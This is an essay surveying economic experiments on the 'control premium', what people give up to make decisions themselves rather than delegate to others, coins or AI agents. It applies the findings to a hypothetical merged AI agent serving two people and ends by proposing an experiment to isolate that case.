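If Ana values choosing her home, and not just the home she gets, she should be willing to give something up to choose it herself. Economists have tested whether people do this when real money is at stake. They use the term "control premium" for the expected gain a person gives up to keep a decision.

A control premium is hard to measure because keeping a decision usually also leads to better results. Some self-employed people and scientists accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere, and economists have suggested that they are paying for autonomy. But someone who runs a café may also like coffee or expect the business to grow. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) warn in *Choosing (not) to choose* that if we attribute every unexplained pay gap to autonomy, we may only be measuring our own errors. Surveys have a similar problem, because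 someone who says they want control over their life may simply expect to run it better than anyone else would. People also differ in how much better they expect to choose than someone else would for them, so an experimenter has to remove the instrumental value of choice separately for each participant.

### Pricing a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz found a way to measure the value people place on a decision right for its own sake in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision. They first observed what people would accept in exchange for a decision right, then had the same people price the same risks without the right.

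In a two-player game, one player, the holder, starts with the right to decide and can keep it or pass it to the other, the partner. Whoever ends up with the right picks one of two risky projects and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100. That number is the project's percentage chance of success, and only the person who decides pays for the effort. Both players earn more if the project succeeds, but they may prefer different projects.

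*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports a repeat of the experiment in France and Japan and gives a worked example. If the favourite project of the holder of the decision right succeeds, she gets 220 points and her partner gets 190. The amounts are reversed if the partner's favourite succeeds, and each gets 100 if the project fails. An effort of E costs 0.01 × E² points.

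1. Each player writes down the project and the effort they would choose, without seeing the other's answers. The holder picks her favourite project and an effort of 50, which costs 25 points.
2. The holder also sets a minimum effort for the partner, in this case 40. She passes on the decision right only if the partner has chosen at least that much.
3. The experimenters turn her answers into two lotteries. Keeping control gives her a 50% chance of 195 points and a 50% chance of 75. Handing over at her minimum gives her a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100.
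4. Later, without telling her where the lotteries came from, they ask for the smallest certain payment she would take instead of each one. She asks for 140 instead of the first and 160 instead of the second.

The partner chooses an effort without knowing the minimum, so the holder can't use the minimum to make the partner work harder. She does best to set it at the effort where she doesn't mind who decides, because a lower minimum could make her hand over the decision on terms she likes less than keeping control, and a higher one could make her miss terms she would have preferred. In the game, the lottery from keeping the decision and the lottery from handing it over were equally good to her. Once she no longer has a decision to make, she values the second lottery 20 points more, so keeping the decision right must have been worth 20 points to her. The lotteries also pay another participant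 what the partner would have received, so any concern for the partner affects both stages alike.

On average, Bartling and colleagues' participants in Switzerland valued the second kind of lottery 16.7% more than the first. Ferreira and colleagues found gaps of 13% to 25%, depending on the country and the version of the game, and 89% of their participants valued the second kind more.

Bartling and colleagues varied how much money was at stake and how far the two players' interests diverged. People valued the decision right more when the stakes were higher, so they would probably mind a merged agent choosing their home more than they would mind it choosing their electricity supplier. They valued it less when the conflict of interest was greater. The method excludes instrumental reasons for keeping a decision, which are strongest when the other person wants something different. The remaining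 value was largest when the partner wanted much the same as the holder, which is close to Ana's position in an outcome-equivalent merger. Even people who agree about nearly everything may therefore be reluctant to merge. People who disagree could be more reluctant overall, since they have instrumental reasons as well.

Bartling and colleagues also give an example from business. The drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham called off a merger in 1998 after their executives couldn't agree on who would run the new company. The companies merged two years later. The executives may have cared about control for its own sake, but they also had pay and prestige to lose, and economists need experiments to separate these motives.

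Ferreira and colleagues accept that this experiment is abstract and demanding for participants. A holder who would accept an effort of 40 might demand 60 because that feels like good bargaining. She would then appear to value the decision right even if she cared only about money. Bartling and colleagues argue that neither confusion nor attitudes to risk can explain their results, but simpler experiments help to check this.

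### Quiz questions and coloured shapes

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, had participants choose between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different question correctly. Participants first estimated the chance of each. In the version published in 2014, participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, compared with 56.4% if they had wanted only to maximise their expected earnings, given their estimates. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings. For example, someone who gives herself a 60% chance and her partner a 66% chance, but still bets on herself, gives up about 9%.

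Because the calculation uses people's own estimates, ordinary overconfidence doesn't explain the result. But participants were choosing whose knowledge to rely on, and the partner didn't decide anything for them. They may also have enjoyed backing themselves in a quiz. Ana's complaint about a merger is that someone else decides for her, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that people would share it.

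In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) removed skill from the task. In the first of two experiments, which they describe in a 2016 draft called *The Intrinsic Value of Control*, 26 participants repeatedly guessed which of two coloured shapes was the winner. In some rounds a correct guess won £10, and in others a wrong guess lost £10. Participants believed there were rules to learn, but the winners were random, so everyone was right half the time. Participants could then hand each choice to an adviser, after seeing the adviser's success rate and fee. In a round with a £10 prize, an adviser who was right 80% of the time and charged £1 was worth about £7, compared with £5 for the participant's own guess.

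Maximising earnings meant using an adviser half the time, but participants did so only about 30% of the time. When the adviser was the better bet, they still kept the choice in 42% of the rounds where they could win money and 43% of those where they could lose it. They paid for an adviser who was worse than guessing only about 3% of the time. An adviser had to be worth £7.53 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as to choose, which implies a control premium of £2.53. The premium was £2.85 when they could lose money. Participants were no more willing to delegate in those rounds, even though doing so might have spared them from blaming themselves for a loss.

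Participants put their own success rate at 49.88% on average, so they weren't overconfident. In a second experiment, 25 people saw the shapes before deciding whether to delegate, and they were slightly overconfident. After correcting for this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found premiums of £3.22 for gains and £2.67 for losses. These participants also estimated fairly accurately how often they had delegated when they should have, so they may have known that keeping control was costing them money.

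Participants might also have doubted the advisers, which were computer-generated but presented as earlier participants. Some had success rates close to 100%. Someone who has guessed shapes for 120 rounds and been right half the time has good reason to doubt that anyone else is right nearly every time. That doubt would make people delegate less even if they placed no value on choosing for themselves.

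### Other people's decisions or one's own

These experiments don't show what people are paying for. Ana might want to make the decision herself, or she might just not want anyone else to make it.

Neri and Rommeswinkel separated the two with a card game. A box holds two cards, and each card has one side for each player. For each player, one card is green and the other is red, and green pays more. The first player bids for the right to pick a card, and a computer draws a random price. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she pays the price and picks. Otherwise, the second player picks from a similar box. Neither can see the other's side of the cards, so when the second player picks his own green card, the first player has an even chance of getting green. If green pays her 75 and red pays her 25, the right to pick is worth 25 to her on average, and she should bid about that much, or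 more if she dislikes risk.

Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's attitude to risk by having them choose between certain payments and similar gambles. After allowing for this, players still overbid by about 20% of the difference between the green and red payments. In another version, the first player's box contained a single card that was green on her side, so winning the auction gave her nothing to choose and only kept the second player from deciding. Players overbid by about as much as before. They seem to have been bothered more by interference, meaning that their result depended on someone else's preferences, than by having no choice of their own. Dislike of interference best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the version and the measure of interference.

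The estimate depends on comparing bids in the card game with answers to a questionnaire about gambles. Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge that other differences between the game and the questionnaire could be mistaken for dislike of interference. For example, someone who gets carried away in auctions would appear to dislike interference.

Ferreira and colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing who the partner was in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's game. In the first version the partner was a person, and in the second it was a simple computer program that always picked the project that favoured the partner's side and drew its effort at random. In the third, the program decided on behalf of a person who did nothing. A dislike of other people's decisions could affect choices only in the first version, while a desire for power over others could affect them in the first and third. In the second,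 the only motive left would be what they call self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision.

The decision right was worth 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan when only the program was involved. Having a person decide, rather than a program acting for a person, lowered the value by 1 point in France and 12 in Japan. The desire for power contributed about 6 points in France and −9 in Japan. None of these smaller effects was significant at the 5% level, so self-reliance seemed to explain nearly all of the right's value. But any flaw in the method would also show up as self-reliance, because a holder who sets her minimum effort too high will probably do so whoever the partner is.

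The disagreement matters for mergers. If people mainly dislike interference, Ana may be happy with a delegate of her own but unhappy with a merged agent that takes Ben's wishes into account, unless the merger leaves Ben's influence over her home unchanged. If people mainly want to carry out their own decisions, it matters less whether the agent also serves Ben and more whether it does what Ana has decided. A delegate that decided everything for her would then be nearly as bad as a merged agent.

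Ferreira and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. Their participants had already chosen a project and an effort level, and may have wanted above all to see their decision carried out. Neri and Rommeswinkel's players bid before they knew which card they would want. Ana is like Ferreira's participants if she has already decided on the sea, but she is like Neri and Rommeswinkel's players if she is deciding whether to join a merger that will cover choices she hasn't thought about yet.

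### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt and colleagues removed the instrumental value of choice more directly. If two options are equally good for someone, choosing between them can't get that person a better result, so anything they pay to choose must be for something else.

In the first step, participants made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A always offered a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600, for an average of 1,350. Lottery B offered even chances of 600 points and a larger prize. A person who cared only about the average would find the lotteries equally good when this prize was 2,100, and a more cautious person would need a larger one. A computer program adjusted the prize after each choice to find the amount that made the participant indifferent between the lotteries. It also tested whether the participant's choices were consistent.

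In the second step, participants were offered lottery A and the version of B that they liked equally well. They could choose between the two themselves or let an anonymous participant choose for them. The other participant received a fixed payment and so had nothing to gain from either lottery. Over ten rounds, the program varied the price of choosing. In some, participants had to pay to choose, and in others they received a bonus for choosing. Someone who cares only about results should refuse to pay anything and accept any bonus.

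The 1,422 participants were willing to pay an average of 67 points, or 5.0% of the expected value of lottery A, to choose for themselves. The amount varied widely between people.

- 53.8% would pay to choose. They would pay 184 points on average, about 14% of the expected value.
- 19.1% wouldn't pay either way.
- 27.1% would pay to have the other person choose. They would pay 119 points on average, about 9%.

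The median participant would pay only 12 points, less than 1%. A minority with strong feelings therefore accounts for much of the average.

The method depends on participants really being indifferent. Freundt and colleagues left out 370 people for whom they couldn't find a point of indifference. Of the participants who chose for themselves, 49.3% picked A and 50.7% picked B, as we would expect if the two were equally good. Among the half of participants who chose most consistently, the average premium was 5.6%, and any remaining advantage of choosing was worth less than 1%. A repeat with about 120 students in a Swiss laboratory, who played for higher stakes, gave an average of 43 points and a median of zero.

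### When a coin decides

In another version, participants who didn't want to choose could leave it to a coin toss. The average amount they would pay to choose fell from 67 points to 33. Among the participants who chose most consistently, it fell to 15 points, no longer significantly above zero. Many people seem to dislike having another person decide for them more than they dislike leaving it to chance. This fits Neri and Rommeswinkel's results better than those of Ferreira and colleagues, who found that participants in France valued a decision right only slightly more when their partner was a person rather than a random program, and participants in Japan valued it less.

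A merged agent acts on purpose, unlike a coin, and part of its purpose is to serve Ben. But it is not a person making decisions about Ana, as a stranger would be. We can't tell from the experiment whether the agent would feel more like a coin or a stranger to her.

Some economists think people like or dislike randomness itself, and the coin toss helps test whether this explains the results. A person who lets a stranger pick between two lotteries doesn't know which they will get, so someone who enjoys the extra randomness might pay to delegate, and someone who dislikes it might pay to choose. The 27.1% who paid to delegate are close to the 29% whom Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found willing to pay for randomness in an earlier experiment. But a coin toss is at least as random as a stranger's choice, so people paying only to avoid randomness should have paid about as much to avoid the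 coin. Randomness might explain the 33 points that remained, but it doesn't easily explain the other half.

Freundt and colleagues mention a further difficulty, which economists call the comparability problem. Participants always knew they could choose, and a person may feel lazy or careless about giving up a choice they could have made. They might have been content if someone else had picked a lottery without asking them. Similarly, Ana might hate handing her decisions to a merged agent, while someone who grew up with one might never miss them. That wouldn't make Ana's reluctance unreasonable, but it would mean we were measuring how much people dislike giving up a choice, which can differ from how much they value having one. This problem affects Neri and Rommeswinkel's result less, because their players had to buy a right they didn't yet have.

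### Paying not to choose

More than a quarter of participants paid to avoid choosing between two lotteries they liked equally, which is hard to explain by a fear of choosing badly. They may have wanted to avoid the effort, or to have someone else to blame if the lottery paid only 600 points. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (a 2026 paper on delegation) treats delegation as both a possible loss of control and a possible relief from responsibility.

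*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) argues that there is as much evidence that people find choice undesirable as that they value it. People constantly give up some freedom to employers, families and governments in exchange for security. These bargains don't prove that anyone dislikes choosing, because security is worth having in itself. Freundt and colleagues offer better evidence, because their participants gained nothing by delegating except not having to choose.

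For these people, a merger that led to the same outcomes could be an improvement. Premise 1, that deciding for oneself has value beyond its results, doesn't describe what they want, at least for choices like this one. If they feel the same way about their homes, they need another reason to refuse a merger.

We can estimate how much participants would lose if the same rule applied to everyone. If everyone had to delegate, those who prefer to choose would lose 184 points each, or 99 points per participant across the whole group. If everyone had to choose, those who prefer to delegate would lose 119 points each, or 32 points per participant. Requiring everyone to choose does less harm, but letting people decide whether to delegate would avoid both losses. This assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone and that people don't mind deciding whether to delegate.

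### Which mergers people would refuse

A person's control premium determines how much better a merger's results must be before they accept it. Suppose a person's own delegate would get them a result worth 100, and their premium is 14%, the average among those who paid to choose. Keeping the delegate is then worth 114 to them, because they value deciding for themselves at 14. They should refuse a merger that raises their result by 5%, to 105, and accept one that raises it by 50%, to 150. If the merger raises it by 14%, they have no reason to prefer either option.

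The table adds a merger that lowers the payoff by 5%. It also includes Ana, whose premium is 20% if choosing is worth 2 to her and the home by the sea is worth 10.

| Control premium | Payoff falls by 5% | Rises by 5% | Rises by 14% | Rises by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ana) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| 14% (average of those who pay to choose) | Refuse | Refuse | Indifferent | Accept |
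| 5% (average of all participants) | Refuse | Indifferent | Accept | Accept |
| −9% (average of those who pay to delegate) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Half of the people who paid to choose, or about 27% of all participants, would pay at least 136 points, which is 10% of the expected value. If the same premiums applied to mergers, roughly a quarter of people would refuse a merger that made them 9% better off. More would refuse a gain of only 5%, and hardly anyone would refuse a gain of 50%.

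To account for these premiums, an agent would have to measure them, and asking people about their attitudes might not help. Freundt and colleagues gave participants several standard psychological questionnaires, including one about how much they like being in control. The answers had almost no relation to what people would pay. Men paid more on average than women, and people who described themselves as willing to take risks paid more than cautious people, but an agent could infer little about Ana's premium from either fact.

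### From a few pence to a whole life

Ten points in the online experiment were worth less than a penny, so the average participant gave up less than 7p to choose, and even those who paid to choose gave up less than 19p on average. People may treat such sums as the price of a small pleasure. On a £300,000 house, 14% would be £42,000, and Ana might well let an agent pick the house to save that much. The students in the Swiss laboratory offered somewhat fewer points when points were worth more, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Bartling and colleagues found that the value of a decision right grows with the stakes, but their stakes were also small compared with a house.

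On the other hand, choosing a lottery reveals very little about a person. Choosing a home, a partner or a career can be part of shaping one's life, which Robert Nozick thought gives life meaning. Someone who would pay nothing to choose between lotteries might give up a great deal to make these larger choices themselves. The reverse is also possible, since a person may enjoy small choices and dread large ones.

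The participants also gave up only one decision, and they still chose what to eat, where to live and whom to see. Freundt and colleagues suggest that autonomy may be like other goods, in that each additional choice is worth less to someone who already has many. If so, the experiment measured what one more choice is worth to people who have plenty, and someone who had merged nearly all their decisions might pay far more to keep the last few. If Ana extrapolates from the 14% to every decision in her life, she may badly underestimate how much she would lose by giving them all up.

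To remove the instrumental value of choosing, the experiment also had to offer people an unusual choice between equally good options. If Robert Sugden is right that choice matters as an exercise of judgement, people may value a close decision more than an obvious one, and may pay more in the experiment than they would when the answer is clear. But Ana may care more about choosing between a home she loves and one she dislikes, because the result matters to her. So we can't assume that a figure from one sort of decision applies to the other.

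The experiments are strong evidence that some people value deciding for themselves, beyond its effect on the result. But they don't establish whether the right premium for a lifelong merger is 1%, 14% or 100%.

### From preference to value

Even if people would pay a large premium to decide for themselves, that wouldn't show that deciding is valuable, because people also pay for things that may not benefit them, such as horoscopes and cigarettes. Whether a preference for choosing gives Ana a good reason to choose depends partly on what makes a life go well.

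On one view, a person's life goes better when they get what they want, at least if they understand what they are getting. The experiments then support premise 1 for the people who paid to choose, as long as they weren't confused. On another view, only pleasant experiences make a life better. The premium would then count in favour of choosing only if people enjoy it, and none of these experiments measured enjoyment well. A third view holds that some things are good for people whether they want them or not. If deciding for oneself is one of those things, someone who pays to avoid it is making a mistake, but we can't tell whether it is one from what people pay.

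Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that people learn to enjoy choosing because things they choose themselves usually suit them better. They also suggest that it is useful to find rewards more satisfying when we get them through our own actions, because we can repeat those actions. If so, people's attachment to choice began as a useful rule of thumb, and a sceptic could say that they misapply it where choosing brings no benefit, as Ana would in an outcome-equivalent merger.

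But the origin of a taste doesn't settle whether satisfying it is worthwhile. People probably enjoy sweet food because sugar gave their ancestors useful energy, yet a drink with no calories can still taste good. It would be a mistake to buy that drink for energy, but not for its taste. Ana can similarly ask why she wants to pick her own home. If it's only because she assumes she will pick better, she should stop caring once she believes the merged agent would get her the same one. If she still cares, she wants to make the choice for its own sake.

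Freundt and colleagues' participants came close to passing this test, because they paid to choose between options they had already treated as equally good. But nobody told them that choosing couldn't improve their results, and some might have kept their money if they had thought about it. A better experiment would tell participants this and then let them revise their offers. Those who still paid would have the preference that most resembles a reason to refuse a merger.

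## Experiments on handing decisions to an AI

In most of the experiments so far, participants could either decide for themselves or leave the decision to a person, a coin or a very simple program. People may refuse a capable AI for different reasons. Someone who won't let an AI pick their investments may want to pick them personally, or may think that machines pick badly. Only the first reason helps Ana, because we have supposed that the merged agent would get her the same home.

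Psychologists call the second reason algorithm aversion, though they use the term in two ways. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to describe people who avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperforms humans. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, define it as a preference for humans over algorithms. Their definition suggests a test in which the same person is offered an AI and a human who would both do the job well. Someone who distrusts machines should accept the human and refuse the AI, while someone who wants to make the decision themselves should refuse both.

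### An AI or another person

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran this test in two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one about hiring and one about forecasting. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They used both agents too little, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Distrust of machines can't easily explain why participants were more reluctant to delegate to a person, so Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that much of what looks like algorithm aversion is a general preference for making one's own decisions.

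People may also refuse both agents because they care about the results and don't believe the claim that one agent performs better. Freundt and colleagues avoided this problem by offering people options they liked equally, but an agent that forecasts better offers better results, so the options would not be equal.

People also delegate a moral decision more often to an AI than to a stranger. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), more than 5,600 people could choose between two donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegate the choice. Some could delegate to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In the second, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. A large majority in every group made the decision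 themselves.

In the first experiment, 44% of participants who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people convince themselves that the AI would decide better so they can avoid a hard choice. When an AI was on offer, participants rated AI's moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. The difference is small, but a real donation shouldn't change anyone's opinion of AI. In the second experiment, 41% of people who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy.

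The participants had nothing of their own at stake, so we can infer little from their choices about whether Ana would let an AI choose her home. We may be able to infer more about whether she would let one decide who gets the last house by the sea. Someone who dreads choosing between her own interests and Ben's could be glad to leave that choice to a merged agent.

*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making*, a 2026 experiment, also found that lenders were more willing to hand lending decisions to an algorithm than to a person. However, borrowers repaid less when the lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm, and they attributed this to the lender's lack of effort and involvement. This gives people an instrumental reason to make decisions themselves, because others may treat them worse if they delegate.

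*On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports the opposite preference. Representative samples in six countries considered ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, and a strong majority wanted a human to decide. But these choices were hypothetical, and in some versions participants read about the human's expertise. Someone could consistently prefer an experienced doctor to an algorithm and an algorithm to a random stranger. Neither preference shows how much they would give up to decide for themselves.

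### Bargaining with an advisor, a coach or a delegate

Personal delegates would have to deal with other people and their delegates. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this with 243 participants in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn, one player made an offer, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns.

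Each group played three games, in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each:

- An **advisor** recommended a move and gave its reasons. The player could follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it.
- A **coach** commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A **delegate** made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now well behind the best models. On every turn, players could use the AI or act alone, and the other players couldn't tell which. Each AI served one player.

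When participants were asked which kind of help they would want if they played again, 44% chose the advisor, 21% chose none, 19% chose the delegate and 15% chose the coach. Yet groups seemed to do best with the delegate. Zhu and colleagues measured the total a group's members gained from trading as a share of the most they could have gained. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% in an earlier study. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor.

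Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. The estimated effect may also be too high, because it implies that groups with access to delegates achieved about 62%, more than the 59.5% that groups of only AI agents achieved in simulations, even though players used the delegate for only about half of their offers.

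### Did people's edits lower the surplus?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to how people changed or ignored the AI's suggestions in the other conditions. Players tended to make small, even trades, such as one chip for one chip, while the AI proposed larger ones that created more surplus. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of those who used the coach changed their offer after its comments. When the coach commented on whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their original answer 96% of the time. Players who used the delegate could not change the AI's offer.

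This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the accepted trades very well. The table shows how many there were and how much surplus each created on average for the two players who traded.

| Game | Offers made with AI | Offers made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 158 trades, 3.20 each | 157 trades, 2.68 each |
| Delegate | 160 trades, 3.29 each | 186 trades, 3.11 each |

Offers made with the advisor did almost as well as offers made by the delegate, despite the edits. Delegate games produced about 179 more units of surplus than advisor games (number of trades times average surplus), and about 158 of those units came from offers that people made without any AI. Players used the advisor slightly more often than the delegate, so low use of the advisor doesn't explain the gap.

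The delegates' bold offers may have encouraged other players to make better offers of their own, although players in advisor games saw about as many good AI-assisted offers without the same benefit. Zhu and colleagues suspect that skilled bargainers were more likely to play without AI when the only help available was a delegate. Time pressure may also have mattered. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, which left advisor users less time to read its advice and make an offer.

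### Was it a control premium?

Many players who preferred the advisor gave control as a reason. One liked it because "I still have full control". Players who wanted no AI mentioned both control and distrust, and one wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". Players in this group were less confident than the others before the game, so a belief that they were unusually good at bargaining probably wasn't why they refused help. Some players who preferred the delegate found it easier, and one wanted someone else to decide.

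Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the advisor as a control premium, but they also say that algorithm aversion is the simplest explanation. Their experiment can't distinguish the two, because nobody could delegate to a human. They also didn't tell players that the AI bargained better than people, so a player might have kept control to earn more. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* that information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, at least at some prices.

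These players also may not have given up any expected gain to keep control. In games with a delegate, players who never used it to make an offer earned slightly more than those who did. If skilled bargainers avoided the delegate, this comparison understates how much it could help an average player. Still, delegates benefited the group as a whole, so a player could share in the gain while others delegated.

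The game also suggests that a merged agent could do better than separate delegates. Even with delegates, groups missed more than a third of the possible surplus, partly because nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. A merged agent that knew all three players' values could calculate the best allocation directly. The players would have a much stronger reason to give up control to it than they had with delegates.

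### Keeping the last word

People seem more willing to use an AI if they can overrule it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this with 300 participants who played rival sellers. One group set prices without help. A second could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could get the algorithm's recommendations and change them. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and the group. Adoption was higher in the group that could overrule the algorithm, and it fell in both groups as participants gained experience.

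However, the right to overrule the algorithm could also look profitable, so participants who wanted it may have wanted the chance to undercut a rival more than control for its own sake. Two sellers who both charged 4 earned 120 each, but a seller who charged 3 while the rival charged 4 took the whole market and earned 180. If the rival was using the algorithm, the algorithm cut the rival's price to 1 for the next round, when each seller could earn 30 if both charged 1. Undercutting the algorithm brought 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for leaving the price at 4, but participants repeatedly tried it. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than in the group without it.

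Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, compared the importance of having the final say with that of getting better results. In the first of three experiments, 211 people imagined investing part of their income through either a human expert or an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm were each expected to earn 3% or 21%, and each either left the final decision to the investor or invested the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

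The average rating was 3.75, close enough to the midpoint of 4 that people showed no clear preference for humans. Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average toward the algorithm, from 2.57 to 4.97. Giving investors the final say over the algorithm moved it only from 3.49 to 3.99. Results therefore mattered much more than control, but Schaap and colleagues had made the higher return seven times the lower one. Someone who would give up 14% of a payoff to make the decision themselves should still accept a difference that large. The choice was also hypothetical, though a later experiment gave people £1 of real money to invest. Across the three experiments, which also covered dating, people weighed control and results differently depending on the subject.

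### What people want to keep for themselves

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if the AI could do the whole task. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than professional tasks or those involving physical or mental health.

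In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted an AI to do less of a task if they worried that giving it up would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. They wanted it to do more if they trusted it, expected to save money or had already used AI for that task. Worries about privacy made no difference once the researchers allowed for the other factors. This is some evidence that people keep activities for their own sake, but a survey can't show that the worry causes the reluctance. Fulfilment may also come from doing something rather than deciding it. A keen cook might be happy for an AI to choose the recipe but still want to do the cooking.

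Respondents who wanted at least some help also described how they would like the AI to work. In about 66% of answers, they wanted it to assist or work alongside them, and in 48% they wanted it to carry out the task or take action itself, with some answers including both. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or overrule what it did. Other respondents may have taken that right for granted, since most people have never used a product that wouldn't let them cancel a booking.

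One experiment suggests that an agent that imitates its principal's choices can be harder to accept than one that does not. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes the experiment, by researchers at the Swiss economics institute TWI with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer. Participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy to use one that maximised their expected winnings, but clearly fewer used one that tried to choose as they would, based on their earlier choices. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the second algorithm's choices as the main reason.

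Perhaps people doubt that an algorithm can learn their tastes, or see no point in considering an agent that only does what they would have done anyway. The second possibility matters for an outcome-equivalent merger. If a merged agent would get Ana exactly the home she would have chosen, she has no reason to hand over the decision unless doing so saves her effort or benefits someone else.

### One's own agent or a shared one

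None of these studies let people choose between an AI that serves them alone and the same AI serving other people as well. In Normann and colleagues' experiment, if both sellers adopted the algorithm, its two copies held the price at 4, as a merged agent would to maximise the sellers' joint profit. But each copy still worked for its own seller, and nobody could choose to replace both with one agent. *The Digital Autonomy Machine Experiment* examined whether people would rather control their personal data themselves or entrust it to a collective body or an automated system. It treated the collective body and the automated system as separate options, whereas a merged agent is an automated system that acts for a group.

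To isolate the effect of a merger, an experiment would have to keep the AI and everyone's results the same and vary only whose goals the AI serves. Suppose Ana and Ben each tell an AI model what they want from a collection of books and vouchers. In one arrangement, a copy of the model bargains for Ana with another copy that represents Ben. In the other, a single copy receives both sets of instructions and pursues a weighted total of their goals.

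The experimenters could run both arrangements in advance and keep only the rounds in which Ana and Ben each get the same things either way. They would tell Ana this, but not what she will get. She would then choose several times between her own agent and the shared one, with different payments attached, as in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's method of varying what people earn for giving up control. One of her choices, picked at random, would count. If she chooses her own agent and £10 over the shared agent and £10.40, but switches when the shared agent comes with £10.60, avoiding the merger is worth about 50p to her.

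Ana must also have the same powers in both arrangements. If she could overrule her own agent but not the shared one, she might pay for that power and not for having an agent to herself. A real merger would probably take away both, so another version of the experiment could restore her right to overrule her own agent and measure how much more she pays.

RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments in which people configured their own agents for social dilemmas, where a person's interests conflict with those of others or the group. Delegating seemed to change how people acted, even though they kept full control over the rules or goals. Ana might likewise ask for more if she knew that Ben's wishes would count against hers. She and Ben should therefore give their instructions before they learn which agent will carry them out.

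In the rounds the experimenters keep, the shared agent's choices may match those of Ana's own agent only by luck. A second kind of shared agent could meet the stricter standard by matching her agent's choices whatever she and Ben wanted. The experiment could also measure how much Ana pays to choose for herself instead of using her own agent. This comparison would need options she likes equally, as in Freundt and colleagues' experiment, because nobody can guarantee in advance that she would pick what the agent picks.

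| Comparison | What Ana would be paying for |
|---|---|
| Choosing for herself or using her own agent | Making the decision without an agent |
| Her own agent or a shared agent that always matches it | Having an agent that serves nobody else |
| A shared agent that always matches her own or one that matches it only in this round | Protection from changes in Ben's wishes |

If Ana pays only in the first comparison, she dislikes delegating, and once she has a delegate, a merger makes her no worse off. If she pays only in the third, she dislikes depending on Ben, and a merged agent that protected her from his wishes would satisfy her. Only a payment in the second comparison would show that she objects to sharing an agent even when sharing cannot affect her result.

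Earlier experiments support different predictions. Neri and Rommeswinkel's players disliked having their results depend on someone else's preferences, which suggests Ana would pay most in the third comparison. Ferreira and colleagues' participants mainly wanted to carry out their own decisions, which suggests she would pay most in the first. People's readiness to choose an AI over a stranger doesn't show which prediction is right. They may find an AI easier to accept because it has no wishes of its own, but a merged agent would act partly on Ben's wishes.
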